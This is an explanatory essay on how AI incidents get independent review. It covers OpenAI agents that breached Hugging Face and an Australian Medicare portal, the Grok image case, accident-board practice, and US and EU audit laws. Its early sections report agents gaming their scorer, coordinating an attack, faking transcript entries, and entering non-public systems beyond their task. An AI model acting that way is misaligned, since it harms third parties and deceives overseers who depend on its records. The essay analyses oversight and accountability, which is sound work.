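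*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation that began when OpenAI invited the team for a two-day visit, agreed on 29 July. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist, so the review was a joint one between the two organisations. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

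For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A reviewer given such a selection sees only what the company thought to search for. On the third visit, OpenAI added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

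They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The internal research model powered roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Many of the agents had a task with no legitimate solution; the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents shared their work on ways to trick the program that scored them, and the attack grew out of that effort.

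About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better fakes that they had missed. The transcripts were also the main evidence, so the investigation relied on records that the agents could falsify, a problem that plane crash investigators rarely have with flight recorders.

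### What the invited team could not examine

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in a public post the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, and how well the safeguards worked. It also left out how OpenAI had handled the warnings, which an outsider would most want someone independent to check.

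METR had asked for more access in its post. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists as its requests the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and automated searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the team got the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but it could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the incident. This precaution was sensible, but it kept the team from testing what the model would do under other conditions.

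Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the team's reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to point out that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

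OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Such a statement is useful because it lets a reviewer with weak publication rights at least signal that something important was cut.

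The researchers disclose in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat risked losing fees if they were too strict, whereas METR and Redwood risked losing access, which may matter just as much to organisations like these.

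### How the two reports differ

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long and the joint review was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm it.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for material that would help them solve their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy. Keeping answers out of reach would partly address a search for solutions, but agents that set out to fool a scorer may also try to fool the monitors meant to catch them. The joint review gives better evidence of the agents' motives because it quotes their reasoning.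 *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially none of that reasoning.

OpenAI's report gives a fuller account of the wider sequence of events, including the activity in May, the missed alerts, and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July, six days after the invited team's period ended. Outsiders would know little about these events without the report, but they have to take most of it on trust. Advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had retained them to assist its lawyers.

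### The Medicare portal

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario". But while reviewing other training incidents in August, it discovered that on 18 June one of its agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's task was to research public spending on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it could not get the figures, it entered non-public parts of the system, ran commands, read internal files and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

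OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. The notification came twelve weeks after the access, and between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI found out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public about two weeks later.

The victim in this case had not noticed the breach, unlike the victim in the Hugging Face case, which detected the attack and would have investigated regardless of what OpenAI did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI therefore controlled when an investigation could begin.

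Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This common reason for delay has some merit, since an early notice may be wrong. But an agency that knows about an intrusion can preserve its own logs, change its passwords and look for damage that the developer cannot see. Kwon conceded that giving people partial information would have been better. When OpenAI found another breach in New South Wales shortly before the hearing, it alerted the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

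The 12-member parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in public and obtained an apology and several useful admissions. Sam Altman declined to appear, and a national parliament has little power over an executive who lives abroad. The committee was also not set up to do forensic work, and its week of hearings on AI covered copyright as well. The government started a task force on the breaches and a review of its own computer systems, and was considering whether the agent's access had broken Australian law. Those inquiries may establish the facts independently, but most of what the public knew by the hearing came from OpenAI.

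A case like this can stay hidden among a developer's many records, as OpenAI's wider search shows. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of its records for more. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site. Outsiders cannot check that claim without access to those transcripts.

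### The images made with Grok

Grok, by contrast, was a released product, and people could see the harm as it happened. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X users then asked Grok, which answers requests publicly on the network, to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

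Outside researchers could examine Grok's images without waiting for the company to disclose anything. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent. Its figure of 2 percent for people who appeared to be 18 or younger is rough because it used another AI model to estimate ages. Outsiders could not learn from the posts what X had tested before it offered the feature, or who had approved it.

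Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X about Grok deepfakes on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Mann (2026) describes the procedure in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision if it finds a failure, hears the company's reply and then decides. It can order changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or to have the platform blocked in the UK.

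Nine months later, Ofcom reported that it had collected extensive evidence with its formal powers and was about to judge whether X had complied. It had not yet issued a provisional view. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that accounts without proof of age could still reach some pornographic material on X, and X had fixed the problem.

However, the law limited what Ofcom could investigate. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another, but not some chatbots that communicate only with the person using them. Ofcom could therefore investigate an image that Grok posted on X but not the creation of the same image in the separate Grok app. After talks with Ofcom, the app's owner, SpaceXAI, restricted such images there too. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people,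 even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

The EU's case concerns what X did before the harm. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reported that they must also send the Commission a separate assessment before introducing a feature that critically changes those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's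 service or closely enough related to it.

The Commission can demand information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures while a case is open, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Before it opened its Grok investigation, it had ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The case was still undecided in early December, so the Commission would soon have to extend the order or rely on what it had already collected.

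The European Commission had already fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, for matters unrelated to Grok. Such fines are rare. The Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings since 2023 and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court.

### How a transport accident board works

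One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, commenting on OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood, wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the rules for airlines, so the NTSB can criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

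If an aircraft engine breaks apart shortly after take-off, the law requires the Board to investigate. Its staff secure the wreckage and flight recorders, then name the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union as "parties" to the investigation. Each party supplies people who know the equipment, but may not send lawyers or insurers. An engineer from the engine maker, for example, may help take the engine apart under the direction of the Board's investigator. The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but the Board writes the analysis without them.

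This party system gives the Board expertise it could not employ permanently. It also lets companies with a lot of money at stake see evidence early, while victims' families have no such role. The Board responds by controlling who takes part. In 2024 Boeing shared unpublished details of the investigation into a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. The Board then cut off Boeing's access to further investigative information and announced that it would subpoena the company to attend a hearing.

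A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence that a court can enforce. The Board uses subpoenas alongside cooperation, and everyone involved knows it can issue them.

At the end of an investigation, the Board states the probable cause of the accident. It doesn't decide who is legally liable, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Regulators and prosecutors can still pursue the company, but they have to make their own case. The roles are separate because a mechanic is more likely to admit that he skipped a check if the interview is meant to prevent the next crash.

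The Board publishes its evidence and final report and addresses recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat. It cannot force an airline or regulator to follow them, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, so a refusal becomes public.

| | Accident board | Hugging Face review | Medicare inquiries | Grok proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
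| Who can start it? | The board | OpenAI, by inviting the team | Government and parliament, once they know | The regulators |
| Who sets its scope? | The board | The team and OpenAI, by agreement | Government and parliament | The regulators, within the law |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No | Doubtful for people and records abroad | Yes |
| Does it separate causes from blame? | Yes | Yes, as it could impose no penalty | Not clearly, with a legal review alongside | No, the aim is to decide on a breach |
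| What had it published by early December 2026? | Usually evidence, causes and recommendations | A report that OpenAI could redact | Mainly testimony | Announcements and updates, with no findings on the cause |

The Hugging Face review was the closest in substance to an accident report, because it tried to explain the agents' behaviour and did not judge the company. But it reversed the party system, in which a manufacturer joins an accident investigation on the Board's terms. METR and Redwood joined OpenAI's investigation on terms set by OpenAI. The regulators have the legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked, but they are investigating whether X broke the law, which gives X's staff good reason to say as little as possible.

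An accident board for AI would have trouble learning of incidents, a problem the aviation board seldom has because crashes are hard to hide. The agency noticed no sign of the Medicare access, for example, so an AI board would depend on incident-reporting duties to know when to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board, since dissolved, applied parts of the aviation model to major hacks in the United States. A federal investigation board for AI has only been proposed.

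### Is voluntary review faster and better informed?

The invited team was faster than the regulators. It published 28 days after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, while Ofcom had no provisional view after nine months and the Commission had no decision after ten. Compelling companies to hand over information can also lead to litigation. Meta, X and TikTok went to court over general demands for information that Ofcom had sent them in February, separately from the Grok case. They lost on 30 October, as Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reported. The dispute lasted eight months, but the ruling should make later demands quicker to enforce, because the judges left it largely to Ofcom to decide what information it needs.

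OpenAI's cooperation also gave the team help that a subpoena for documents might not have secured. The company raised the limit on how much text the team's AI tools could process per minute from 40 million to 400 million tokens, the fragments in which models read text. One of its researchers also helped check nearly 19 million further records for hidden messages.

Part of the difference in speed, though, comes from the questions each investigation has to answer. Ofcom has to decide whether a company broke the law and give it a full chance to reply, and the decision may cost the company a tenth of its revenue. The invited team had to describe what some agents had done over a few days. METR recommends narrow early investigations because they supply basic facts sooner. Investigators with legal powers can also release early findings. Accident boards usually publish a preliminary report about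 a month after a crash and take a year or more over the final one.

Pressure from a regulator can also work quickly. X restricted the image feature three days after Ofcom first contacted it. X was also facing public anger and pressure from other governments then, so Ofcom was not the only cause, but the company did meet Ofcom's four-day deadline for a response.

The more serious weakness of voluntary review is that the developer decides which incidents are reviewed. OpenAI invited outside researchers after Hugging Face had already made the attack public. For some part of August and September, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare case, and it chose to gather more facts before telling anyone affected. Good cooperation in one case also does not guarantee a sound review in the next, particularly if the invited researchers believe that a severe report could keep them from being invited again.

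The aviation model suggests that an investigator can have legal power over a company and still get its cooperation. Boeing had strong reasons to help the Board understand its aircraft, even though the Board could order the company to appear at a hearing. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory incident disclosure because a rule would set "clear expectations" where the company had been trying to devise its own standard.

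## What outside review do laws and agreements require?

Three US states have enacted the kind of incident rule that Kwon said OpenAI would support, but the rules would probably not have covered the Medicare case. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries after someone tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. An agent that reads internal files on a health portal injures nobody, so OpenAI would have had to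 report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that showed this higher risk.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, while California and New York mainly require them to publish what they do. The European Union has a regulator that can examine models directly, and six companies have made a set of promises to the White House.

### The annual audit in Illinois

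Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law of its kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It applies to any "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

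From 1 January 2028 such a developer must publish and follow a framework, which is its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and must retain an auditor each year to check whether it has complied. The auditor therefore judges the company's conduct largely against the company's own plan. If the framework promises to consider outside testing before a major release, the developer can consider it, decide against it and still comply. The plan must address ten subjects, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, but the developer decides how strict to be on each. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room to criticise a weak plan.

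The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois Act has no rule on rotating auditors and does not expressly ban them from selling other services to the developer. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is uncertain whether a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

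The developer must give an auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking. The text does not mention interviews with staff or experiments on models. An auditor could ask for both, but the developer would have an argument for refusing.

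The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and its conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those reasons allow. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but the Act gives auditors no such right. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The legislature exempted full reports from public records requests, so it evidently expected the state to obtain some, but it did not require developers to hand them over.

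Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but one that finds a breach of the framework gives the attorney general grounds to sue. This gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

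The Act also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This part of the law would protect an engineer who told the attorney general that managers had misled the auditor about compliance, but not if she told METR instead.

### Disclosure in California and New York

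California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use much the same thresholds and definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and Illinois's as a common regulatory model. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new model, summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can simply report that. Neither the California nor the New York law requires an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

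California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. New York also places a supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services. These rules give officials information they would otherwise lack, but it comes from the developer, and no outside party has to check it before publication.

In September 2026 California added two laws about outside reviewers. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as competent to assess AI risks. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for recognising them and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help shape the standards for its own reviewers.

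The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an organisation accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result and the organisation is free of the company's control. No developer has to hire such an organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The law does give developers one modest reason to take part, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

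AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California law on AI without joining a state register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois law:

- An auditor may not have a business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
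- It may not evaluate its own work. A group that had helped a developer to build its monitoring, as Goodfire is to do at OpenAI, could not later audit that monitoring.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter under audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, so it does little to stop the hope of future employment from influencing their work. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the list.

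The auditor's report goes to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. The report must at least describe gaps in the evidence and access available to the auditor. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation.

An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems right, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to use the registered auditors. AB 1405 also covers only audits of compliance with California law, so an auditor could do the Illinois audit without meeting AB 1405's independence rules.

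### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on providers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US states, and sets no minimum revenue for the provider. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because those parts also rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. But the Act also gives the European Commission powers to investigate for itself, which it has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

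A case might begin with the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can alert the Commission under Article 90 that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a technical interface or to the source code. Article 93 lets it tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

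A provider that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission picks the experts, which avoids the main weakness of the Illinois audit, that a developer can replace its auditors with friendlier ones.

However, an evaluation happens only if the Commission decides to have one, and the Act does not require it to publish the result. A developer could go years without an outsider examining its models under Article 92. The Commission had not decided the Grok case after ten months. That case came under a different law, but it suggests that a contested AI Act case could also be slow.

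A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, though developers may comply in other ways.

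### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page document with four commitments:

- The company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and that stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
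- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

The monitoring applies during training as well as deployment, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so on paper the Accord covers the stage at which the Hugging Face incident arose. It also provides for checking whether safeguards work, which is better than checking whether a company has followed its own plan.

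But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, not as a law, and Trump called it "morally binding". It names no government auditor or common testing method, and the companies are to develop the standards in regular meetings among themselves. A company could also choose not to sign. Microsoft is not a signatory, although Satya Nadella attended the event.

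OpenAI presented its November programme with four outside assessors as part of its response to the Accord. Anthropic gave METR access in October, but it had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so the Accord does not explain that decision. Both companies also have committees that could satisfy the fourth commitment. OpenAI's dates from 2024 and belongs to its nonprofit, but it may still qualify because *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (Report, 2026) describes committees "within or alongside" the companies' boards. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of two directors elected by its trust. The Accord would achieve more if it led the other four signatories to admit evaluators on similar terms.

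### The requirements side by side

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who reviews, and who chooses and pays | What the reviewer may see | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | No duty to publish an evaluation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |
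| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | An auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | As in Illinois, with lighter duties for smaller developers | No required outside reviewer | – | Framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
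| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | No required outside reviewer | – | Framework and risk summaries | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state recognition | If a developer wants a review, it chooses and pays | As agreed | The state's criteria | Loss of recognition | Criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with California law on AI | The developer normally chooses and pays | As agreed, with gaps noted in the report | The register, but not the audits | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
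| White House Accord | Six signatories | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company engages | As agreed | As agreed | None | Signed September 2026 |

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk frameworks among the bill's requirements for developers, which vary with company size.

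Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this approach, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". OpenAI has also backed independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

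The main dispute is about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. It is debatable whether an Illinois duty signed in 2026 but starting in 2028 would count as new. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve stronger state laws, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which laws are stronger, and a state audit with full publication and a federal audit by a licensed verifier might each be stronger in one respect.

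Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear what form AI legislation will take, and states may move faster. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress, which ends in early January, does not pass it. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

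Lieu also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and mainly involved an internal model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

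At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asked for one standard across all fifty states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year bar on state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which for audits would mean starting from Illinois's.

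### A developer with $1 billion in revenue

A hypothetical developer earns $1 billion a year, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and sells it across the United States and Europe. It has not signed the Accord or the EU's code of practice.

In January 2027 New York's law takes effect alongside California's, and the developer must file a disclosure statement in Illinois and pay a share of the cost of administering that state's Act. During the year it publishes reports on new models and sends states summaries of the risks from internal use. None of these requirements brings an outside reviewer into the company. The European Commission could send one under the AI Act, but if it has no particular concern about the model, the developer may go through 2027 without any compulsory outside review.

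The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. A developer could invite bids from three firms and hire the one with the least demanding audit plan. If the auditor delivered its report on 1 October, the developer would have until 31 October to publish it with redactions. The first audit may reveal little, because the duty to follow a published framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hired an auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

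If the developer refused an audit, its first penalty would be at most $1 million, or 0.1 percent of its revenue. The auditor in the earlier invented example charged $2 million a year, so refusing could cost less than complying, at least until the maximum penalty rises to $3 million. A lawsuit and bad publicity would add to the cost of refusing. If the developer refused the Commission access for an evaluation, the fine could reach 3 percent of revenue, or $30 million.

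A company that earned $400 million would not have to undergo the Illinois audit, however capable its model, but the Commission could still evaluate that model. If Congress required an audit as strict as the Illinois one, Illinois could designate it as equivalent, and a developer could then satisfy both requirements with a single audit.

### Formality or withdrawal?

The Illinois audit could easily become a formality. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, where false reports were common. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's rotation rule and its threat of decertification. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the result, but a developer can still drop an auditor after a harsh report. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards, but the field has few agreed methods for judging the most advanced models. Nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's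 work to check it.

Publication rules make a superficial audit easier to recognise, though they don't prevent one. Each report names the people who carried out the audit and the information they reviewed, so readers can see if a developer changes auditors after a critical report, or if an auditor relied on documents alone. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

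Voluntary arrangements can give reviewers far more than the law does. METR can talk to Anthropic's staff and publish its views without permission, and Illinois guarantees its auditors neither. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, and the Accord would give METR no legal way to continue its review. When OpenAI offered its assessors less than Sam Altman had promised, nobody could take the company to court. A developer has the most reason to withdraw when a reviewer is close to a damaging finding, which is also when the public most needs the review.

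Judging by these texts, the weaknesses of the mandatory audit look easier to fix than those of the voluntary arrangement. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers fees to fund the administration of its Act. The legislature could let the state assign auditors and pay them from such fees, and could require that the attorney general receive an unredacted copy of the audit report. Developers could then no longer reward lenient auditors with another contract, provided the state did not consult them about renewals. No comparable change would secure METR's role at Anthropic, because that arrangement is voluntary and depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

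Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, the government could remove a bad verifier, but if developers may choose among the licensed ones, a verifier could still gain business by being lenient until the government notices. Assigning verifiers to developers would remove that incentive, but it would also reduce the competition that Fathom hopes will improve verifiers' methods.

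## What happens when a review body is dissolved?

Governments, like developers, can dismiss reviewers. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating how hackers linked to China had got into the country's telephone networks. The board did not review AI, but there is unusually good evidence of what its closure interrupted, because it had published a severe report on one large technology company and was partway through an inquiry involving at least nine others.

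### A board that rested on a president's order

In 2020, Russian intelligence broke into several US agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, starting with that one. ProPublica explained in 2024 that a president can create a board quickly by executive order but cannot give it congressional funding or the power to subpoena witnesses.

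The board started in early 2022 with fifteen unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector. Its chair was an undersecretary at DHS, and its vice chair was a security executive at Google. It could not choose its own cases. Except for incidents that set off a formal federal emergency response, its reviews had to be assigned by the president, the secretary of homeland security, or the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that ran the board.

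The president had ordered the board to review SolarWinds first, but the secretary and the CISA director had it start with a flaw in Log4j, software that runs on millions of computers. The board's second report covered Lapsus$, an extortion gang, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

### The report on Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that the board linked to the Chinese government read emails in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group had stolen a signing key, the secret code Microsoft uses to certify that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge that certification for an ambassador and open their mailbox without a password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open government and business accounts too.

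The hackers reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the breach before Microsoft did because it had written its own alert for a type of log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence.

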